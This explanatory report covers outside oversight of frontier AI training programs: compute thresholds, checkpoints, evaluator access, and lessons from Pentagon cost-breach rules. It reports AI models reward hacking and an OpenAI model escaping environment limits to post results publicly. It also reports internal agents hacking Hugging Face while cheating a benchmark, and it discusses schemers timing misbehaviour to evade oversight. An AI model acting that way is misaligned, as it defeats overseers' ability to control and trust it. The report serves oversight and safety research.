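# Monitoring and oversight of large AI training programs over their lifetime

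## What a training program is and what an overseer needs to see

A training program is all the work that produces and maintains one large AI model or family of models. It includes planning, budgeting, training, testing, use by the company's own staff, release to customers, updates and retirement. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable models, and their programs run for months before the public sees anything. Overseeing a program means following it from outside the team that does the work, closely enough to notice problems while someone can still act on them.

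For most of this field's short history, outsiders received a nearly finished model, tested it for a few days and wrote up the results. A training program also produces a lot of other evidence, most of which stays inside the company.

### The plan and the pretraining run

Before training starts, the developer decides how large the model should be and how much data it should learn from, and reserves the computer chips. The usual measure of the size of a training run is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers commonly estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that determine its output) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹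 × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission favours this measure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) because it combines model size and data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The records at this stage are budgets, chip reservations, compute estimates and the results of small trial runs. Normally only managers and senior researchers see them. The European Commission dates a model's life cycle from the start of the large pretraining run, which excludes planning, but it still expects developers to estimate their compute before that run begins. If the estimate is below the legal threshold, it expects them to keep checking actual and expected use against that threshold. An overseer has good reason to want the estimate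 early, because it is a baseline record of what the developer intended, and nobody can reconstruct it honestly once the run has departed from the plan.

Pretraining comes next. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in enormous quantities of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more probable. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that models learn to do a wide variety of tasks this way and that researchers cannot easily predict which ones. An overseer can therefore learn the model's size from the plan, but get only a rough idea of its abilities.

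The run generates logs of compute and prediction error, lists of datasets, notes on hardware faults, and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash or return to an earlier state. Checkpoints are just as useful to an investigator, who can question the model as it was in the fourth week, for example, if the developer has kept that checkpoint.

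European law gives authorities access to some of this information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, developers must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. National authorities request it through that office. The public gets a summary of the training content, and voluntary disclosure has added little. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, scored OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquired the data for two of its models. OpenAI had disclosed only that the data included material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

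### Reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training

A pretrained model continues text. Developers use post-training to turn it into a model that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks on a computer. One main part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which staff collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. The other is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task in a prepared setting, called an environment. A grader, often another program, scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely, and the cycle repeats.

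The model learns from the score, and the score can be wrong. Suppose the task is to repair a piece of software, and the grader counts how many automatic checks the repaired version passes. A model can get full marks by fixing the real fault or by rewriting the software to produce only the outputs needed to pass the checks. Because both approaches get the same score, training strengthens both. Researchers call the second one reward hacking.

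A model that learns to use tools during this stage is also acting on computers well before anyone has judged it fit for release. OpenAI describes its o-series models as products of large-scale RL on chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and these models search the web and run Python code while they reason.

Post-training records are the most informative in the program for an overseer. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists them: the intermediate checkpoints, the environments, the reward signals, the fine-tuning datasets, the rollouts (full transcripts of the model's attempts), and the history of how the developer responded to warning signs. These records are also among the most closely guarded, since a competitor could learn a great deal from them. Until 2026,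 hardly anyone outside the post-training team saw them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to a pilot in which Apollo is to receive relevant code and datasets, RL results with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

### Testing, internal deployment and life after release

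Evaluation means giving the model questions or staged situations and analysing what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, for instance at hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour. The developer has all the scores and transcripts, and outside testers have those from their own tests. The public sees a selection in the system card, a report that companies often publish with a new model. System cards sometimes give little detail about the methods used.

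Outside testers work in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model but got four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard in the field. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers also often share a single connection to the model and hit its usage cap. Some outsiders do get access earlier. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates.

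Meanwhile the company has usually begun using the model itself, which is called internal deployment and often precedes release. Apollo Research notes that an internal model may have wider permissions than any customer's copy, such as modifying code and running commands on company systems, and that staff may start using it before anyone has assessed it fully. Access ranges from a few teams or executives to the whole company. The records from this stage are session transcripts, lists of who holds which permissions, flags from automatic monitors, and the messages in which staff discuss what the model did. Security and research staff see them.

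Fewer formal rules apply to models used only inside the company that developed them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. It seems less clear whether this covers a model that only speeds up its developer's research.

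Release adds records of customer use and incidents, and the model can still change afterward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, documents a changed version of a model already on sale, with a new round of safety evaluations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has argued for testing a model again whenever an update adds new tools, allows longer inputs or lets customers fine-tune it, and also when research elsewhere gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

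Retirement gets the least attention. The European Commission's guidelines define when a model's life cycle begins but not when it ends. Yet an old model can still affect its successors, because developers sometimes build fine-tuning datasets from the output of earlier models. Its records may also be needed to investigate a serious incident. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers, warns that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of the incident. An overseer who wants those records therefore has to ask the developer to keep them before an incident occurs.

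### Why a test of the finished model misses part of the risk

Some harm happens before there is a finished model to test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's internal use of a new model that could work alone for very long stretches. OpenAI had instructed the model to post certain results only to an internal channel, but it got round the limits on its environment and published them on a public code-sharing site. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added a monitor that examines whole sessions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged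 what they missed to be of low severity. The replay was small, and this is OpenAI's own account. But an outside tester who saw the model only at launch would have arrived after the worst of the problem had been fixed, and would have needed OpenAI's records to learn about it.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned RL run.

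Training may also hide a fault. Apollo Research makes this case for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In Apollo's analysis, a schemer escapes detection only if it times its misbehavior well enough that it never misbehaves visibly under effective oversight, and its reasoning is too opaque for researchers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A half-trained model might scheme clumsily or write out its intentions in plain language, and further training might remove these signs but leave the goal. A checkpoint from the middle of the run would then contain evidence that the final one lacks.

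Apollo says it is very uncertain about this. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in practice, and that both kinds of test would miss a goal that stays hidden throughout training. It also hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the matter. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve any long-term goal.

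A weaker form of the argument, which doesn't assume that models scheme, has better evidence. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises findings that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use very reliably and that some adjust their answers when they do. Researchers at OpenAI observed that by the end of one RL run, a model's reasoning about how it might be graded had become so elaborate in some scenarios that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. If that difficulty grows during training, earlier checkpoints are worth having whether or not models have hidden goals.

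A test of the final model can reveal a fault without revealing its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Apollo Research explains that a model may learn to game its training from one broken dataset, which the developer can remove, or from mild pressure spread over hundreds of environments, which is far harder to undo. Apollo suspects that hurried teams will favour the more convenient diagnosis. When reward hacking spoils a run, the team can fix the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data meant to overwrite the habit. Even if each repair is sensible, after enough of them the team has in effect selected for a model that no longer shows the symptom, and only the log of decisions records how often the team made such repairs.

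### Threshold alerts and continuous review

An outside body can follow a training program through threshold alerts, which work like smoke alarms. Somebody sets a level in advance, and everyone has to respond if it is exceeded. Developers already use such alerts on themselves. OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under the European code, developers choose trigger points, such as a date, an amount of compute or a stage of development, at which they run a lighter set of tests.

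A threshold alert needs a measurable quantity and a baseline to compare it with. If the log for the model planned at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP reaches 9 × 10²⁴, an overseer needs the original estimate to know that the run is 50 per cent larger than planned. Behavioural alerts need a baseline too. Flags on two per cent of a model's sessions may be alarming or ordinary, depending on what the same monitor found at earlier checkpoints. An alert also covers only what its designers thought to measure. An RL run can teach a model to fool its grader while using exactly the planned compute and showing rising scores.

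Continuous review resembles bank supervision, in which examiners stationed inside large banks read the books and question the staff even when nothing looks wrong. Anthropic has used this comparison for its own plans to admit outside evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used it to criticize the company. He argued that big banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice behind them, while six researchers in an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

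Continuous review requires access and skilled people, and his objection bears on both. On access, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, depending on the needs of each evaluation: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers who did the work. The list covers most of the records described above.

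People qualified to oversee training programs are scarce. Questioning a checkpoint, searching training data for a faulty reward and reconstructing a team's decisions require different skills, and Apollo expects that different organisations may have to supply them. NPR reports an estimate that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the people who know enough to do the work have friends or former colleagues at the companies under review. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* records that METR and Redwood Research, two of the best-known nonprofits in the field, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks for a pilot review in the summer of 2026.

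## How governments already watch large public programs

Governments have monitored big technical programs from the outside for decades, usually because they were paying for them. In the United States, the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Department of Defense to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises past fixed percentages of the planned figure. Since 2009, if the rise is large enough, the program must also end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies in writing that it should continue.

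The Nunn-McCurdy Act is named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, who pushed it through after the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile ran far over budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, McCurdy was relying on the embarrassment of senior officials, who would have to announce a higher price and ask whether the weapon was still worth buying. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was skeptical and compared reporting after the fact to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

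### Baselines and breaches

The Nunn-McCurdy Act covers only the largest defense programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), these are those expected to spend more than about $525 million on research and development or $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars. Highly sensitive classified programs are exempt.

Each program needs a baseline, a record of its planned cost, schedule and performance. The original baseline dates from just before full-scale development, which begins with an approval called Milestone B. The Pentagon may revise the baseline later, for instance at another milestone review or after a restructuring, and the newest version becomes the current baseline.

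Two unit costs matter. The program acquisition unit cost is everything the program spends on development, procurement and construction, divided by the number of units. The procurement unit cost counts only procurement. Both depend on the size of the order. The Pentagon once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, and the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the program acquisition unit cost rose 17 percent, enough to set off an alert, because the same development costs were spread over fewer bombs. Congress has since softened the consequences for programs whose costs rise mainly because of a deliberate change in quantity.

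Program managers report unit costs every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end, and must report at once if they have reasonable cause to think that a program has crossed a line. A senior acquisition official in the Army, Navy or Air Force then decides whether it has. If so, Congress must hear within 45 days. The notice has to explain the increase, describe what the department is doing about it, and name the officials responsible for managing the program and controlling its cost. There are two levels of breach:

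| Type of breach | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more | Notice and a detailed report to Congress |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more | The same, plus a root-cause analysis and termination unless the Secretary certifies the program |

After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must determine why the cost grew. The Secretary also consults the Pentagon's cost-assessment director on what it would cost to finish the program as planned, to finish it with reduced requirements, or to buy something else. To save the program, the Secretary must certify that it is essential to national security, that no acceptable alternative costs less, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the program is a higher priority than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers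 can control further cost growth. The certification is due within 60 days of the deadline for the detailed report to Congress.

Even a program that is allowed to continue loses its Milestone B approval. The department must restructure it to deal with the root cause, then approve it again before it can sign contracts without special permission. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* also bars a program from committing money to any major contract if Congress has not received its report or certification.

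### Why Congress added the original baseline

Until 2006 the act measured growth only against the current baseline, so the Pentagon could hide an overrun by revising the plan. Suppose a missile's unit cost starts at 100, the Pentagon raises the baseline to 145, and the cost then reaches 155. Against the current baseline, the cost has risen about 7 percent (155/145 − 1), less than half the increase needed to trigger an alert. Against the original baseline, it has risen 55 percent, which is a critical breach.

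The loophole worked best in small steps, because a single jump from 100 to 145 would have been a critical breach. The estimate could go from 100 to 114, then 129, then 145, with a new baseline after each rise, and no step would reach 15 percent. Under current law, the third step is a significant breach because 145 is 45 percent above the original baseline. The Pentagon can now revise the original baseline only after a critical breach.

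An American nuclear warhead program is a real case with almost the same numbers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined it in a 2025 report on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds warheads. NNSA's first cost report for an alteration to the W88 warhead put the cost at $1.45 billion. NNSA set a new baseline of $2.62 billion in 2016, and by September 2023 the estimate was $2.83 billion. That is 95 percent above the first figure but only about 8 percent above the second, which NNSA uses as its basis for comparison. The Defense Department had ordered changes to the work, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone managed the program badly, but someone who saw only the 8 percent figure would have no reason to ask what caused it.

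### Tracing a breach to its cause

Congress came to think that it was learning about overruns but not their causes. In 2009 it created a Pentagon office for Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses (PARCA), which had to explain each critical breach as part of the 60-day review. The office was short of staff from the start, and in March 2010 it asked outside research centres, including the RAND Corporation, for help. *Methodologies in Analyzing the Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (Blickstein, Drezner and colleagues, 2012) describes how RAND investigated breaches in six programs, including the Joint Strike Fighter and the Zumwalt-class destroyer.

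The analysts start with the explanation that the Army, Navy or Air Force gave Congress, which they treat as a hypothesis. They request interviews immediately because former program managers can take weeks to find, and they end each interview by asking for help reaching the next person. Meanwhile, they write what they call the speeding ticket, a one-page record of which unit cost exceeded which threshold and by how much. They also recalculate the unit costs from different official documents and investigate any mismatch. For example, two documents may give different figures for how many units the contractor produced in a year because one counts units by inspection date and the other by the date troops received them.

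Next, the analysts build a timeline of events in the program, such as a failed test, a strike at a factory or a change in what the Army wanted. They also graph how planned spending and unit cost changed from year to year, then compare the graphs with the timeline. An event should explain both the timing and the size of a change in cost. If the Pentagon halved its order but unit cost rose only 5 percent, the explanation is incomplete, and the analysts keep looking. Finally, they estimate roughly what share of the cost growth is due to each cause.

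Tracing cost growth to its root cause depends largely on knowing when to stop. Official reports often attribute the growth to a revised estimate. RAND's analysts do not accept that as a root cause, because officials revise an estimate for a reason. They might find that the new estimate included an extra test, that engineers had requested the test after a technical problem, and that the growth began with that problem. The cause can also lie outside the program. For one military communications satellite, the analysts traced much of the growth to changes in the commercial satellite industry.

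PARCA supplied a form for the results with eight possible causes. Three concern the baseline: unrealistic estimates, immature technology and unrealistic performance expectations. The other five concern what happened afterwards, such as unstable funding, unexpected engineering trouble or poor work by officials or contractors. This division is useful because it separates programs that began with an unsound plan from those that ran into trouble later. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that those with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. The manager who reports a breach in such a program may not be at fault, having inherited an unrealistic plan.

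Sixty days was little time for this work, so RAND delivered a short narrative, the completed form and a briefing before the Secretary decided whether to save a program. It usually finished the full report after the decision.

It is less clear today who does this work. In the U.S. Code as printed in August 2025, the provision requiring the analysis assigns it to the Secretary of Defense and does not mention PARCA. GAO describes it as a job for the Pentagon's program office in consultation with the cost-assessment office. If GAO is right, the people who ran the program help explain its failure, which a separate office was supposed to prevent. The published explanations are also uneven. The Congressional Research Service found that some program reports from 2012 to 2022 gave technical detail, while others attributed the breach only to cost growth, which does not explain it.

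### What the alerts have achieved

The Pentagon averaged about 5.7 breaches a year over the 13 years from 1997. It recorded 37 from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. In the ten years beginning in 2012, it recorded 24, or 2.4 a year, and half were critical. GAO counted 79 major programs in an earlier annual assessment, so at the recent rate roughly 3% of programs breach a threshold in a given year.

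Few of these programs are terminated. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that four of the 37 were terminated through the act. A significant breach carries no threat of termination, so four out of 24 critical breaches is a fairer comparison, and even then the program continued about five times in six.

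Sentinel is one of the programs that continued after a critical breach. Northrop Grumman is developing the nuclear missile to replace the Air Force's Minuteman III, which has been in service for half a century. The program also includes replacing more than 600 silos, command centres and other facilities in five states. The Pentagon approved full-scale development in 2020, and the breach came in January 2024. POGO puts the cost growth at 81 percent. The Secretary of Defense certified the program so it could continue, but the department withdrew the program's Milestone B approval, cancelled its baselines and ordered a restructuring.

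Two years later the program was still in trouble. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that a February 2026 GAO review put the cost at $141 billion or more and the delay to the first flight at about four years. The Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software's design or delivery schedule. But GAO also thought the breach had given the Air Force a chance to correct earlier mistakes, including problems with the design of the launch facilities.

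The Air Force originally planned to convert old Minuteman silos for its Sentinel missiles. In an October 2026 notice quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, it wrote that key milestones "were no longer achievable due to cost and schedule risks" of those conversions. It now intends to build new silos, and Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* connects the move to the program's cost breach and the restructuring that followed. On PARCA's form, this would probably go under unrealistic estimates. The mistake was already in the plan that the Pentagon approved in 2020, more than three years before the cost alert exposed it.

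The Pentagon has been slow to approve a new baseline for Sentinel. General Dale White, who oversees the program, told senators that a cost estimate would be ready by summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. In September he said, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now," as Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026) reports. He was comfortable with what he had seen and still expected a new Milestone B decision on time. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* gives December as a possible date for that decision, with a first test flight in June 2027. Until the Pentagon approves the new baseline, no one can say by what percentage Sentinel exceeds it. The nuclear agency has also not begun the usual cost reports for a related warhead,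 the W87-1, because Sentinel's delays prevent an accurate estimate.

POGO argues that the procedure has become "a simple box-checking exercise" in which the Secretary assures Congress that a weapon is essential and funding continues. It also objects that the law is reactive, and the evidence supports this second criticism. Most cost growth happens during development, yet 20 of the 37 breaches came during production, often because total cost growth took years to reach the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, as many as 255 days can pass between a manager's first reasonable belief that a critical breach has occurred and the Secretary's certification. The act also leaves out operating and support costs, which POGO puts at two-thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost.

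Nunn and McCurdy were trying to make cost overruns visible, and they succeeded. Congress knows much more about the cost of buying weapons than it did in 1981. The fall in the number of breaches is weaker evidence of success, because tight budgets, fewer new programs and the cancellation of troubled ones could each have caused it. The Pentagon's programs also still run late. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, though the headline mistakes that duration for the delay. GAO also found that several programs had not set new delivery dates, so overseers have no usable date from which to measure the delay.

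The act seems to provide visibility with little or no power over the decision. POGO wants the 2027 defence authorization act to require faster reporting and fresh approval from Congress after a program's second critical breach. The Secretary would then no longer make the final decision on a program that the department itself wants to keep.

### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department runs nuclear construction projects that can cost billions of dollars, and it has a simpler rule than Nunn-McCurdy. Any project that needs a new baseline must have an independent and objective root-cause analysis and a plan to correct what the analysis finds. The rule has no percentage threshold, so a manager cannot avoid the analysis by revising the baseline in small steps.

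A separate law from 2011 requires the nuclear agency to notify Congress within 30 days of setting a baseline for a defence construction project above $65 million, and again within 30 days of determining that the cost will exceed the baseline by more than 25 percent. The agency then has 90 days to announce whether the project will continue and to submit an assessment of the root causes. Unlike the Pentagon, it does not have to presume the project cancelled until someone certifies it.

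In 2025, GAO checked whether the agency was meeting these requirements. The agency had notified Congress of the baselines for all 14 projects that the law covered. Seven had exceeded the 25 percent threshold or probably would, but the agency had sent notices for only two, both late. In November 2022, Energy Department documents indicated that parts of a uranium processing plant in Tennessee would exceed the threshold. The cost of the plant's main building has since risen from $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion, but by June 2025 Congress still hadn't received a formal notice about that building.

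Agency officials pointed out, fairly, that they had kept the committees informed through monthly reports, quarterly updates and emails. But an email does not require anyone to justify the project or explain the overrun. GAO also learned of laws that may reduce bonuses for officials and awards for contractors who give notice of cost growth. The agency's officials thought this might discourage prompt reporting, and it probably does.

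The root-cause analyses were poor too. Officials at the White House budget office agreed that the analyses did not get to the causes. The nuclear agency's officials blamed a lack of guidance and said that the project staff who wrote them had concentrated on lessons for future projects. The department's rule requires independence, but one of its reports describes root-cause analysis as a process involving the people directly responsible for managing the project. Those people know the most about what happened, but they also have the most to lose from a frank account. The nuclear agency's cost office had planned to place its own staff in project teams earlier to guide their reporting, but scaled this back because it had too few people.

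### What carries over to AI training

Keeping the original baseline is the easiest practice to apply to AI training. A developer could make an overrun look small by raising its compute estimate halfway through a run, just as the Pentagon could with its cost estimates before 2006. So the overseer needs a dated copy of the first estimate that the developer cannot quietly replace.

The Energy Department's rule about new baselines may suit AI even better than a percentage. Requiring a written explanation from someone outside the team for every major change of plan would cover changes that add no compute, such as a new grader. It would also produce the records that RAND's method depends on. RAND could match events to costs because the Pentagon had filed reports on the same programs year after year, and an investigator of a training program would need equally regular reports, written as the program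 ran.

Other parts of the comparison are much weaker. Congress pays for weapons and can stop paying, so a freeze on contracts is a real penalty. A private AI company spends its investors' and customers' money, so an overseer would need some other legal power to halt a training run. Training runs also lack a public baseline, because the plan normally stays inside the company, whereas Congress receives a weapon's planned cost in regular reports. Secrecy need not prevent reporting, since the nuclear agency sends Congress its unit costs in a classified appendix, but someone first has to require the company to report.

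Weapons programs and AI developers also have different incentives when they make estimates. A weapons program has reason to underestimate its cost, because a low figure helps it win approval. If exceeding the plan triggered an alert, an AI developer would have reason to estimate high to avoid one, unless a high estimate would bring the run under stricter rules. If the developer alone sets the baseline, it could therefore be too high or too low, so an overseer would need an independent estimate to compare it with.

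The most serious difference is that a training run's compute use doesn't measure its danger. Under Nunn-McCurdy, the cost overrun is all or much of the harm, so tracking cost tracks what Congress cares about. Compute figures don't show whether a model has learned to fool its grader, and a run can use 50 percent more compute than planned because of faulty hardware and produce nothing worrying. A threshold can mislead even when the measure is close to the harm, as when the guided bomb set off an alert while getting cheaper. For AI, the measure is further from the harm, and there is no reason to suppose that 15 or 25 percent would be the right alert thresholds for a training run.

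The Pentagon's timetable would not work for AI training either. Its 255 days are about 6 percent of a 12-year weapons program, and the same share of a six-month training run is 11 days. A 255-day procedure would end after the developer had finished the model and perhaps started selling it.

The presumption of termination is more promising because those who want to continue a program must justify doing so. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this does little when the person who certifies the program also wants it to survive. An AI company that let its own chief executive certify a troubled training run would have the same problem, and would also face pressure from competitors that had not stopped.

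## Deciding which training programs to oversee

The Nunn-McCurdy Act applies only to programs above a spending threshold. An AI overseer needs a threshold too, because most of the models that companies and universities train could do little harm. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have based theirs mainly on training compute. American states add a test of the company's revenue, and European law adds a test of the model's capabilities.

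### The tests now in law

| Law or bill | Who or what it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models as capable as the most advanced ones, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
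| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in 2024 |

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

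The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this test.

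The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and expects actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, and the developer's duties continue while it considers the argument. If a model is below the threshold but seems just as capable, the Commission can still designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel dates from June 2026 and in November was still scoping its first work, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

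These rules cover only general-purpose models, however much compute their training used. The Commission judges whether a model is general-purpose by a lower compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and by whether the model can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed much of the rest of the Act in July, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the rules for these models kept their original timetable.

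### How to count compute

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Two of those six operations belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

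6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is more than twice the European threshold and about a quarter of the American one. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and engineers count only those when estimating training compute. If 40 billion of the 200 billion parameters were active, the same run would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below both thresholds.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the European Commission's examples assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 56 days to train the dense model. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. This tolerance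 matters near the threshold, since a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may be using 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Pretraining is only part of the total compute. Suppose the developer has also trained a larger model, with 500 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. The developer uses this model only internally, as a teacher that generates training text for the smaller one, a practice called distillation. The teacher generates five trillion tokens, and the smaller model trains on the best trillion. In RL, the smaller model then generates ten trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Finally, the developer fine-tunes it on ten billion tokens of examples written by people. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token.

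The total depends on which of these activities the rule counts. The table gives the total in units of 10²⁵ FLOP under three rules: one that counts only the compute used to adjust the model's own parameters, the European guidelines, and a wider rule proposed in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025).

| Activity | Parameter adjustments only | European guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
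|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Teacher writes 5 trillion tokens | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training on the best trillion | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model writes its RL attempts | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Training on those attempts | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on human examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **3.7** | **4.6** | **10.6** |

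The European guidelines require developers to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard, so all five trillion of the teacher's tokens count. The guidelines don't mention RL attempts by name, but the same rule should cover them because they are also text that a model generates for its own training. Developers may leave out the computation used to train a teacher or a reward model (an RL grader), and the computation used for safety tests and failed experiments.

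This model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP only under the wider rule. California counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, RL and other material changes. On an ordinary reading, that excludes compute used for the teacher model. The company's smaller model would therefore fall outside the American laws, even though its development used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

The narrower choices about what to count can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it then generates six trillion tokens of RL attempts and is trained on them, that training brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Including the computation used to generate the attempts raises the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the threshold.

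Casper and colleagues want the wider rule because a developer could otherwise move work into whatever the rule exempts. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported a direct development cost of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues say that much of its ability came from distilling a stronger model, and that the reported figure left out the stronger model's cost. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for proposing to leave out versions that a company trains and then drops. They would count all five versions if a company trained five and released the best.

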